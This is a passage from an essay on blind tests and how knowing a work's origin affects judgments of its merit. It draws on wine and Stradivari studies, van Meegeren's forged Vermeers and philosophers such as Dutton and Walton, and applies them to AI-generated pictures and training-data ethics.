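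Recognising a wine is a different skill from judging how good it is. There is fairly strong evidence that experts can recognise wines, but weak evidence that they agree about quality. In a study by Vanessa Harrar and colleagues, neither experts nor novices consistently preferred a £400 champagne to an £18 one. Experts as a group can also be wrong for a long time. In the 1970s the wine seller Steven Spurrier had leading French experts compare French and Californian wines blind, and California won for both red and white.

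An illustrator who can identify AI pictures very accurately may likewise be a poor judge of their quality. But the wine studies are no evidence that her ability to identify them is imaginary.

### Stradivaris behind dark goggles

Most violinists believe that old Italian violins, especially those by Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", sound better than new ones. In *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues wondered whether players were partly responding to the multimillion-dollar price, and cited brain research on wine and price as a reason to ask. Their study was the first double-blind test of whether players prefer new violins or celebrated old ones.

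The test took place in a hotel room in Indianapolis during a major violin competition. Twenty-one experienced violinists wore dark welders' goggles in dim light, and a dab of scent under each chinrest covered any smell of old wood or varnish. The violinists played two Stradivaris, one Guarneri and three new violins. The three old violins were worth about $10 million in total, roughly 100 times as much as the new ones.

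Each violinist had 20 minutes to play all six violins and choose one to take home. Thirteen chose a new violin and eight chose an old one. The most popular violin was new, and the least popular was a Stradivari from about 1700. The researchers then asked what kind of violin the players had chosen. Three guessed correctly whether it was old or new, seven guessed wrongly, and seven said they had no idea.

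One of the 21, John Soloninka, had expected to hear the difference. "It was hilarious how wrong my impressions were at the time," he wrote in a comment that appears in National Geographic's *Violinists can't tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012). In Slipped Disc's *how I blind-tested old violins against new*, a participant recalls ranking some violins before the experiment, when he could see the instruments but didn't look at their labels. His ranking matched their prices, with a modern violin at the bottom and an old Italian one at the top, and the result "seemed obvious" to him. He may have heard real differences in quality, or the look of the old wood may have influenced what he heard.

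The study exasperated the French soloist Hugues Borsarello, who loves old Italian violins. According to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*, he objected that a great violin needs a concert hall and an orchestra, and that the old violins tested had to be excellent examples in top condition. He called Claudia Fritz, the lead researcher, and offered to help design a better test.

*Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014) describes a blind test in which ten well-known soloists tried 12 violins, including five Stradivaris, for 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and another 75 in a 300-seat hall near Paris. They used their own bows and could compare the violins with their own instruments. Six soloists chose a new violin when asked to pick a replacement for their own on an imaginary tour. The soloists also made 69 guesses about whether a violin was old or new, and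 got 33 right.

The third paper, *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), tested the audience. Players often say that a Stradivari sounds quiet to its player but carries to the back of a hall, a quality they call projection. Soloists played pairs of violins, one new and one Stradivari, behind a screen that let the sound through. The 55 listeners near Paris thought the new violins projected better, with or without an orchestra. So did 82 listeners in New York, who also preferred the new violins.

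In another part of the Paris test, seven soloists each played a concerto excerpt, and listeners guessed whether the violin was old or new. They were right in 122 of 273 guesses, or 45%. About 84% of the audience mistook the first violin, an old one, for a new one, and 76% mistook the next, a new one, for an old one.

### Objections to the violin tests

Moving to a concert hall answered the complaint about the hotel room, but not the one about the choice of instruments. In Indianapolis, the researchers had picked the three new violins that impressed them most from a larger pool, while the owners of the old violins wouldn't let anyone change the strings. In New York, the new violins were chosen blind from 15, but two of the three Stradivaris were used because they were the only others available. The AI Art Turing Test has a similar problem, because Alexander tried to find the best AI pictures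 for it. The violin tests can show that good new violins compete with some famous old ones, but they are weaker evidence about the average violin of either kind. Fritz and colleagues accept that they don't know how representative their violins were.

Joseph Curtin, one of the main researchers, makes violins for a living and so has an interest in the result. In Paris, a dealer who had helped borrow the old instruments took charge of them, and Curtin could touch them only under supervision.

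Laurie Niles (2014) wrote in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* that violinists tell her an old Italian instrument can take years to learn, so a new one should win a test that lasts a couple of hours. She also pointed out that the soloists guessed in the last seven minutes of a long session, with 30 seconds for each violin.

Her first point is a good reason for caution about the soloists' preferences, but it doesn't apply to the listeners' guesses in Paris. Without telling the audience, the researchers had asked those seven soloists to play their own violins, which they knew well, and listeners still couldn't identify the old ones. Thirty seconds is a fair test of an acoustician's claim, quoted in the 2012 paper, that any musician can tell "immediately" whether an instrument is antique or modern. Niles doubts that many players would make that claim. If the difference emerges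 only after years, a blind test could hardly detect it, because nobody could hide a violin's identity from a soloist for that long.

Some blind tests have favoured Stradivaris. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* reports that they did well when listeners could switch freely between recordings, but not in live performances. It questions the live tests because listeners have to remember one violin while hearing the next and because nobody matches the loudness. The new violins in New York may have won partly by being louder, since listeners there generally preferred the violins that projected best. But fewer than a third of the explanations that listeners gave for their preferences mentioned projection.

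### Before or after the first sip

A label might change what people experience, or only what they say about it. Someone who calls an expensive wine delicious may really enjoy it more, or may not want to look ignorant.

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty, Baba Shiv and Antonio Rangel tested whether the price of a wine affects how much people enjoy it. People in a brain scanner tasted wines that they believed were different and sold at different prices, not knowing that some were the same. They rated one wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost $90 than when they thought it cost $10. At the higher price, the scans showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain that researchers associate with pleasure. According to Science 2.0's *Neuroscience and marketing if you pay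 more you think things are better*, the same people liked a $5 wine best when they tasted the wines without prices.

Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) asked why the researchers needed scans when they could ask people which wine they liked. Scans help because people can lie about enjoying a wine, or flatter themselves, and brain activity is hard to fake. But the extra pleasure could have come from the thought of drinking a $90 wine rather than from its flavour.

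Rangel argues in Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception* that taking price into account can be sensible, because the senses are unreliable and it helps to combine them with whatever else we know. Suppose a wine tastes like a 6 out of 10 to someone who expects a 9 because of the price. If she gives both equal weight, she will experience it as a 7.5. If she gives her palate 80% of the weight, she will experience it as a 6.6. With equal weights, a viewer who expects a 3 from an AI picture that looks like a 6 would arrive at 4.5, even without disliking AI companies.

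Combining the two makes sense only if the expectation is accurate. Rangel thinks people are right to expect better wine at higher prices, but the untrained tasters in Goldstein's study enjoyed expensive wine slightly less. Whether it is reasonable to expect little from an AI picture also depends on which pictures people will see.

Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely used timing, rather than brain scans, to separate experience from report. In their 2006 experiment, which Goldstein and colleagues summarise, people drank beer with added vinegar. One group learned about the vinegar before tasting the beer, and another learned after tasting it but before rating it. The people who knew beforehand gave significantly lower ratings.

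Both groups knew about the vinegar when they rated the beer, so both had the same reason to say that vinegar doesn't belong in it. Learning about the vinegar after drinking could change how people remembered the taste or what they said about it, but not how the beer had tasted. The extra drop in the first group's ratings must therefore have come from knowing about the vinegar while drinking.

Researchers could do the same with AI labels, using three groups who all see the same generated picture. One group would never see a label. Another would learn that the picture was AI-generated after looking at it, once it had gone from the screen. The last group would know before they saw it. The total label effect then splits into two parts:

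total label effect = (no label − told after) + (told after − told before)

Suppose the average ratings are 5.0 with no label, 4.7 when viewers are told after looking that AI made the picture, and 4.2 when they are told before. Of the total 0.8-point drop, 0.3 comes from viewers changing the rating they report, and 0.5 depends on knowing the origin while looking. Viewers who mark AI pictures down out of loyalty to artists can do so whenever they learn the origin, so their protest should lower both labelled groups' ratings about equally and cancel out of the 0.5-point difference between them. That difference could come from a halo effect, a harder search for faults or less effort to find meaning in the picture.

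Testing the moral question requires another version of the experiment, in which everyone knows from the start that AI made the picture. Some viewers would learn before looking that the developer had copied artists' work without permission, and others only afterwards. If ethical objections change how the picture looks to people, the first group should rate it lower than the second. If objectors are only registering a complaint, the timing should make little difference.

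The design is harder to use with pictures than with beer, because viewers who suspect AI have in effect labelled the picture already. Researchers would need pictures that most people take for human work, and would have to ask viewers afterwards what they had assumed. If the total effect were the 0.47 standard deviations that Malecki and colleagues found, and half of it depended on knowing the origin while looking, researchers would also need about 280 viewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that half.

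### What failing a blind test proves

According to *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, believers in old violins would have to show that experienced players, under double-blind conditions, generally prefer old instruments and can reliably tell them from new ones. The ten soloists did neither, so they evidently did not perceive the difference that players often claim to hear, at least with those violins and in the time they had.

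The soloists guessed correctly 33 times out of 69, or 48%, with a margin of error from roughly 36% to 60%. That rules out a difference any soloist would notice at once, but they could still have perceived a small one that let them guess slightly better than chance.

The soloists couldn't tell which violins were old, but they did hear differences between them. They had firm likes and dislikes, and rejected some violins outright. How well people do in a blind test can depend on the task. In the wine research, too, people could usually tell red from white by smell alone but were misled when they had to describe a dyed wine.

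Failing a blind test does not show that someone was pretending. Soloninka sincerely expected to recognise the old violins, and he later reported his own mistake in public. If a critic says that generated pictures look lifeless and then picks one as her favourite in a blind test, she was wrong about that picture, but she may have accurately described what she experiences when she knows that a picture is AI-generated. If she objects that the developer took artists' work without asking, the test has no bearing on her objection, because it is not about how the pictures look.

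The comparison with AI art is limited because the judges' motives differ. Tasters and violinists may have money or pride at stake, but they had no reason to think it was wrong to make a cheap wine or a new violin. A taster who finds she likes the $5 bottle best can save money, whereas an opponent of image generators gains nothing by learning that she admired a generated picture, and may look harder for faults next time. These experiments therefore can't show how much moral disapproval adds to the effect of an AI label.

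## Forged Vermeers and whether a work's origin is part of its merit

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, an authority on seventeenth-century Dutch painting, mistook a new forgery by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren for a work by Johannes Vermeer. Announcing the discovery of *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, Bredius called it "every inch a Vermeer" and praised its colours and the painter's understanding of the Bible story.

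Critics had refused to take van Meegeren's own work seriously. According to Dutton's 1979 article *Artistic Crimes*, he planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for critics to praise it and then reveal himself. They would have to admit either that their judgment was unreliable or that he was as good as Vermeer. He used badger-hair brushes, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment and found a way to make new paint crack like old paint. But the first fake earned so much that he kept quiet and painted more than a dozen, in the styles of Vermeer and two of his contemporaries.

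One of van Meegeren's forged Vermeers reached Hermann Göring. After the liberation of the Netherlands, investigators arrested van Meegeren over the sale, and six weeks later he told them he had painted the picture, according to the New Statesman. Nobody believed him, so the investigators asked him to demonstrate his methods, and he began a new picture, *Jesus among the Doctors*. In September 1945 a charge of forgery replaced the charge of collaboration. Later tests on the lead and radium in the paint confirmed his story.

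### When the critics were wrong

The fakes' reputation collapsed after the confession, though they looked the same as before. Bredius was wrong about who had painted *Emmaus*, but it is less clear whether he was wrong about how good it was.

Dutton thinks *Emmaus* was a plausible Vermeer, if perhaps not a fine one, and might have deserved a place in a museum if it had really come from the seventeenth century. He calls the later fakes "poor van Meegerens and execrable Vermeers". Following a suggestion by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he explains how experts could have accepted them. Each fake contained a little more of van Meegeren's own manner, such as heavy-lidded, sunken eyes. Once experts had accepted one fake as a Vermeer, they compared the next one with it as well as with the real Vermeers.

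If Dutton is right, the critics' main mistake came before the confession, when they overlooked visible faults. But he was writing decades after everyone knew the pictures were fakes, and that knowledge changes how people look at them. Medical Xpress (2011) describes an Oxford study in which people in a brain scanner looked at portraits labelled as genuine Rembrandts or as fakes. When they saw a supposed fake, they tried to work out why experts had rejected it. Someone who looks at van Meegeren's faces that way will probably find faults in them.

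After the confession, the critics could have correctly said that imitating Vermeer in 1937 was a smaller accomplishment than painting like him in the 1660s, but they would have made a second mistake if they had decided that the colours of *Emmaus* were dull.

### The argument that only looks matter

Some philosophers think even that last verdict has no place in a judgment of the picture as art. Their argument has three premises:

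1. A picture's merit lies entirely in what people can perceive in it.
2. Changing the label changes nothing that people can perceive.
3. A judgment of merit is biased if it changes when nothing relevant to merit has changed.

If this argument is sound, any judgment of merit that changes with the label is biased, and every positive bias index in the labelling experiments measures prejudice.

In essay extracts reposted by Subjective Newsreader (2019), the psychologist Ellen Winner traces the first premise to Monroe Beardsley, who held in the 1950s that we should judge a picture only by its perceptual properties, not by who made it or when. In 1965 Alfred Lessing applied the idea to van Meegeren's forgeries, calling it "a piece of snobbery" to think a work aesthetically better because it is genuine. Lessing still thought forgery was harmful. He argued that a forgery lacks originality, but that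 originality is a matter for art history, not for a judgment of how the picture looks.

The writer Arthur Koestler made a similar charge against collectors who would pay an enormous sum for a Picasso drawing but have no interest in a reproduction they can't tell from it. He thought such collectors were at best confused and at worst snobs.

### What the maker did

Dutton rejects the first premise. He imagines a man listening to a recording of difficult piano studies by Liszt and marvelling at the pianist's speed and control. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The man loses his enthusiasm, although the recording sounds the same. Dutton thinks this reaction is reasonable, because the man was admiring a feat that no pianist had performed.

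Dutton argues that all art, including painting, involves performance in this sense. Fifteenth-century Italian artists had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, and Filippino Lippi covered the robe completely with the cloak. Anyone can enjoy the results, but viewers have to know about the problem to appreciate them as solutions. For Dutton, forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what somebody achieved.

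Dutton calls it philistine to reject a picture completely on learning that it is a van Meegeren, and equally philistine to say that the discovery makes no difference. Smith might later come to admire the engineers. By the same reasoning, someone who learns that a landscape came from an image generator should stop admiring the brushwork as brushwork, but may still find something to admire, though perhaps not much, in what the user or the developers did. Dutton quotes the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon is hardly an achievement, because it was too easy.

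Lessing could accept nearly all of this. He and Dutton agree that van Meegeren accomplished less than Vermeer, but disagree about whether that belongs in a verdict on the painting. Lessing is right that the confession changed nothing if "merit" means perceptible merit, while Dutton is right that it changed a great deal if merit includes achievement. Dutton would resist this division, because he doubts that anyone except perhaps an infant ever experiences a work of art as mere shapes or sounds.

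Some of what a maker did also shows in the work. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *The aesthetic attitude to art* (2019), Winner describes experiments by her doctoral student Angelina Hawley-Dolan, who used 30 pairs of pictures. Each pair matched a painting by an abstract expressionist with a similar-looking one by a child or an animal. People with no training in this kind of art chose the artists' works as better more often than chance, even when the labels were swapped. They explained that those paintings looked "more planned" or "more thought-out".

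These viewers resisted a false label because they could see good reasons to. That gives the first premise some support, since much of the artists' achievement turned out to be visible. But a picture can look planned even if nobody planned it. A generator that has learned from millions of carefully planned pictures can produce one that looks thought-out, and a viewer can then find out how much thought went into it only by learning its history.

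### Seeing a picture as one kind of thing or another

Walton argued in his 1970 essay *Categories of Art* that the second premise is partly false, though it seems obvious because a label beside a canvas doesn't alter the paint. *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* (Savčić, 2025) explains and defends his view. We see a work as belonging to a category, such as painting or Cubism, and the category determines which features stand out. Walton calls a feature standard if a work needs it to belong to the category, variable if it doesn't affect whether the work belongs, and contra-standard if it tends to exclude the work. Flatness is standard for paintings, so we don't fault a portrait for being flat. The arrangement of colours is variable, and a lump sticking out of the canvas would be contra-standard.

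Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes works called guernicas. These all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces are moulded in relief, each with different bumps and ridges. People there would see Picasso's picture as an unusually flat guernica. They would notice its flatness and take its figures for granted, as we take the flatness of paintings for granted. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton guesses that the picture, which we find violent and disturbing, would strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful".

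If so, two people can see the same lines and colours but perceive different qualities in them. The second premise holds when the question is whether a patch is grey, but not when it is whether a picture looks lifeless.

Walton thought some of these perceptions were more correct than others. He gave four considerations that help decide a work's correct category: how many of the category's standard features it has, whether it is more rewarding when seen that way, whether its maker intended it to be seen that way, and whether the maker's society recognised the category. The critic who expected SHL0MS's Monet to look more like a real place may really have seen a failed realistic landscape, but by Walton's criteria that perception was mistaken, because the picture is nearly abstract and belongs in a different category.

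The philosopher Nick Zangwill has a simpler explanation of the guernicas. When people call something lively, they often mean lively for its kind. A seal from Minoan Crete, for example, can be dynamic by Minoan standards but less dynamic than most seals from Mycenae. Picasso's picture might be lively for a painting and lifeless for a guernica, though its liveliness is the same in both cases. Savčić replies that no painting could then be livelier than even a strikingly lifeless guernica. That doesn't follow, because guernicas can be livelier on average even if some paintings are livelier than some guernicas. If Zangwill is right, some of the label effect on words like "lifeless" comes from viewers comparing the picture with different things, and that part would shrink if researchers asked everyone to compare it with the same few paintings.

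### How far Walton helps critics of AI art

A critic who rates a picture lower when it is labelled as AI-generated might use Walton to defend her rating. She could say that the label revealed the picture's true category and that she then saw it correctly. Two details of his theory make this defence difficult.

Walton said that people can't see a work in a category just by deciding to, or by learning which category is correct. In the symposium *"Categories of Art" at 50*, introduced by Cavedon-Taylor, Madeleine Ransom develops his suggestion that seeing in a category is a skill, which people usually acquire by looking at many examples. A one-line label can't teach that skill, although it might prompt someone who already has it to use it. Ransom adds that people who learn from an unrepresentative set of examples will make skewed judgments. Someone who learned what AI art is like from careless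 pictures on social media might see carelessness in a good AI picture.

Walton's categories also depend on how works look, not on how they were made. Works that look like etchings form such a category, but etchings themselves don't, because "etching" names a process. "AI-generated" also names a process, whereas DALL-E's house style is visible. By Walton's original rule, a generated picture that looks exactly like an Impressionist river scene doesn't look like a different kind of picture just because software made it. Other philosophers would relax the rule. Ransom thinks we can see historical categories such as Cubism itself, not only the Cubist style, and David Davies argues that the relevant categories needn't be ones we can tell apart by looking. A critic who wants "made by a person" to count as a category would have to side with Davies.

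Savčić draws a more radical conclusion about AICAN, an image generator built at Rutgers University. Its developers trained it on more than 80,000 pictures from five centuries of Western art and penalised it for copying any established style. Savčić argues that its unedited pictures have no correct category, because nobody intended them to be seen in a particular way and no society recognises the kind of thing they are. On this view, the pictures are like clouds, and one viewer can call them vivid and another cold without either being mistaken.

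That would protect harsh critics and enthusiasts equally, and it would stop critics from saying that an enthusiast had got the picture wrong. But the argument applies to few of the pictures in the experiments. When someone asks for a harbour in an Impressionist style, the result has the standard features of a category that people have recognised for well over a century, and the person who typed the prompt intended it to be seen that way.

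The third premise is also weaker than it looks. A judge who gets new evidence about a work's merit can reasonably change her verdict, even though the merit itself hasn't changed. Someone who learns that a Vermeer is fake has a reason to look again, and may find a badly drawn hand that she had missed. Her second verdict is then better than her first, provided that she doesn't re-examine only the pictures she already dislikes.

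### Copies by the artist, an assistant and a forger

Most people don't judge pictures as Beardsley recommended. Wolz and Carbon, in *What's wrong with an art fake?*, found that people rated identical pictures lower for quality, and their artists lower for talent, when the pictures were labelled as copies. Some of this effect may come from disapproval of fraud, or from knowing that copies are worth little money.

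Winner and her colleagues tried to rule out price and deception as reasons why people value forgeries less. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes how they showed people an original artwork and asked them to judge an identical copy, which they said was by the artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. The forger's copy lost the most value. The assistant's copy also lost more than the artist's own copy, although both were signed by the artist, would sell for the same price and involved no deception.

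Winner thinks what remains is "a mystical, magical belief" that the artist's hand and mind have touched the object. People want to read the traces of the artist's mind, and a copier's mind interests them less. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom reported five experiments on why people value originals more than perfect duplicates. They found evidence that people value the original both as a unique creative act, which is close to Dutton's view, and for its physical contact with the artist.

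The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, reported a different result for the copy experiment in its account of a talk by Winner. The picture was by April Gornik, and the two signed copies were each priced at $53,000. People who compared Gornik's copy with her assistant's found neither more beautiful nor better overall. The two accounts are compatible if people valued Gornik's copy more in some other respect, such as originality. In that case they kept their opinion of how the picture looked separate from their interest in who had made it, as Lessing would have wanted. If they rated the assistant's copy as worse to look at, the belief in a special touch influenced a judgment to which it is irrelevant.

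The difference between the assistant's copy and the forger's comes closest to an ethical objection here, since it includes disapproval of deception. But the copies also differed in price, so the comparison can't show how much the disapproval mattered. The assistant's copy is more informative about AI, because people cared that the artist hadn't painted it even though nobody had been wronged. Viewers who rate a generated picture lower may likewise care that no artist made it, without thinking about training data.

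Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, bases a theory of AI art on this kind of inference. She argues that people looking at art try to trace the object back to a person who had an idea, struggled with a material and meant something by the result. She calls this agency mapping, and says that signs of effort, rarity, physical contact and deliberate choice make it easier. Viewers may find a generated picture attractive, but they struggle to connect it with anything a person did. She expects this to make them angry that the normal rules of authorship have been broken, and uneasy that something without a mind has produced what looks like expression.

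Dolese presents a theory, not a new experiment. The theory fits the finding that labels affect ratings of meaning and price more than ratings of looks. Dolese also treats photography as a precedent. People first dismissed photographs as mechanical, then accepted them as art once they learned to see the photographer's choices in the framing and timing. If people learn to see a user's choices in generated pictures, the label effect should shrink.

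The theory explains why people mark AI art down but doesn't show that they are right to. Dolese notes that expert users may put a lot of thought into refining a picture and that viewers can't see this work. A viewer who says that nobody made any choices could therefore be wrong. Even if nobody did, she could be wrong to conclude that the colours are ugly.

### Lesser achievement and imaginary faults

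Dutton, Walton and Winner give critics good reasons to care about a work's origin, but none of those reasons justifies criticising a picture for faults it doesn't have.

Dutton borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey that helps show which judgments depend on an object's origin. Suppose we have been enjoying an object as a primitive carving and learn that it is a natural accident, like a piece of driftwood. We can still call it angular or jagged, because those words describe its surface, but not witty or economical, because those words credit a maker.

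By this test, the complaint that SHL0MS's Monet showed no talent was about its maker, while the complaint about its splattered reflections was about its surface. If the label had been true, it could have justified the complaint about talent but not the one about the reflections.

Words like "lifeless", "cold" and "soulless" fall between the two. A critic may mean only that no person made the picture, or that the faces are stiff, which people can check. Or she may mean the kind of perception Walton describes. If so, she needs to explain which category she is seeing the picture in and why it is the right one. Asking which of these she means is usually more useful than asking whether she is biased.

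### Whether a wrong in the making can be an artistic flaw

Van Meegeren's pictures were forgeries because he deceived people about who painted them. The usual moral complaint about AI-generated pictures is that a company took artists' work, and it would still apply if every picture were honestly labelled. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral flaw of any kind can make something worse as art.

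Autonomists treat moral and artistic value as separate. In 1998, James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean defended a moderate version of this view, which allows both moral and artistic criticism of the same work but holds that a moral flaw is never in itself an artistic one. An autonomist who accepts that image generators rely on theft can therefore think that a generated picture of a harbour is beautiful and that nobody should have made it.

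Berys Gaut defends the opposite view, ethicism, in *Art, Emotion and Ethics*. He argues that a work is worse as art, in one respect, if it expresses unethical attitudes. His main argument concerns the responses that works are meant to produce, such as amusement at a cruel beating in a comedy. If the cruelty is a reason not to be amused, the amusement is unwarranted, and the comedy fails in that respect as comedy. Daniel Jacobson and other critics reply that a joke can be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it, so the comedy could have a moral fault and still succeed as comedy.

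Even if Gaut is right, ethicism gives little reason to mark down an AI-generated picture of a harbour because of the training data. Ethicism concerns the attitudes that a work itself expresses, and a picture of boats at dusk expresses no attitude to copyright. A few generated pictures do express one, such as a cartoon that imitates a living illustrator's style and mocks her for objecting. An ethicist can count the contempt expressed in that cartoon as a flaw.

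Ted Nannicelli comes closer to the artists' complaint in *Artistic Creation and Ethical Criticism* (2020), where he argues that ethical criticism should also consider what artists do to make their works. In 2000, for example, Santiago Sierra paid four women who were addicted to heroin to have a line tattooed across their backs. Nobody can describe the work without describing how he treated them, so it is hard to judge it as art and ignore the treatment. At the other extreme, if a painter steals the paint for a still life, the theft is wrong but has nothing to do with what there is to appreciate in the picture.

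Training on copied pictures lies somewhere between these cases. The copying matters more than stolen paint would, because the model gets its ability from the copied pictures. But a viewer can fully understand the harbour without knowing about the copying, which isn't true of Sierra's line.

A critic could also argue that merit includes what the maker accomplished, and that taking other people's work makes the accomplishment smaller and so lowers the merit. But a model trained on a million licensed pictures relies on other artists exactly as much as one trained on the same pictures without permission. Paying the artists makes the reliance fair, but it doesn't give the user any more of the credit. To mark down only the unlicensed model's pictures, the critic has to claim that fairness is part of artistic achievement, as it is part of winning a race. That is plausible in an art competition with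 rules about sources. Outside one, it needs an argument, and an autonomist will say that calling the training unfair already covers the whole complaint.

### Three identical harbours

Suppose three digital files show the same harbour at dusk and are identical pixel for pixel. The first came from a model whose developer had licensed every training picture and paid the artists. The second came from a model trained on the same pictures without permission. Users gave both models the same one-sentence prompt. An illustrator painted the third by hand on a tablet over four weeks, from her own sketches.

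| | Perceptible merit | Achievement | Should someone have made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed model | Same | Small for the user | Artists agreed, but may lose work |
| Scraped model | Same | Small for the user | Artists did not agree, and may lose work |
| Human hand | Same | Four weeks of skilled work | No objection on these facts |

A critic may fairly judge the licensed harbour a lesser achievement than the illustrator's. She may also object morally, but only to the effect on artists' jobs, which Goetze thinks royalties would not cure, and not to theft. If she criticises the water as muddy, that criticism must apply to all three harbours.

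The harbour picture made with scraped training data may fairly be judged more harshly on moral grounds than the one made with licensed data. On most views, the two should be judged equal as achievements, since the users did the same thing and the models relied on the same pictures. A critic who praised the light on the water, then called it garish after hearing about the scraping, would be making the mistake described in the looks-alone argument. She could fairly say that she no longer enjoys the picture, because that describes her own response rather than the light.

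The illustrator's harbour may deserve more credit than the other two for achievement, but not for its colours. That extra credit also depends on details that a "human-made" label leaves out. If she had spent the four weeks copying the generated file stroke by stroke, she would, like the assistant who copied Gornik, deserve credit for patience and accuracy but not for the composition. If she had traced another illustrator's picture without permission, the moral verdict on her picture might be worse than on the licensed model's.

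An experiment that told viewers which model was trained on licensed work and which on scraped work would also test Dolese's theory. If people mark AI art down only because they can't trace it to a human maker, they should rate the two generated harbour pictures equally low.
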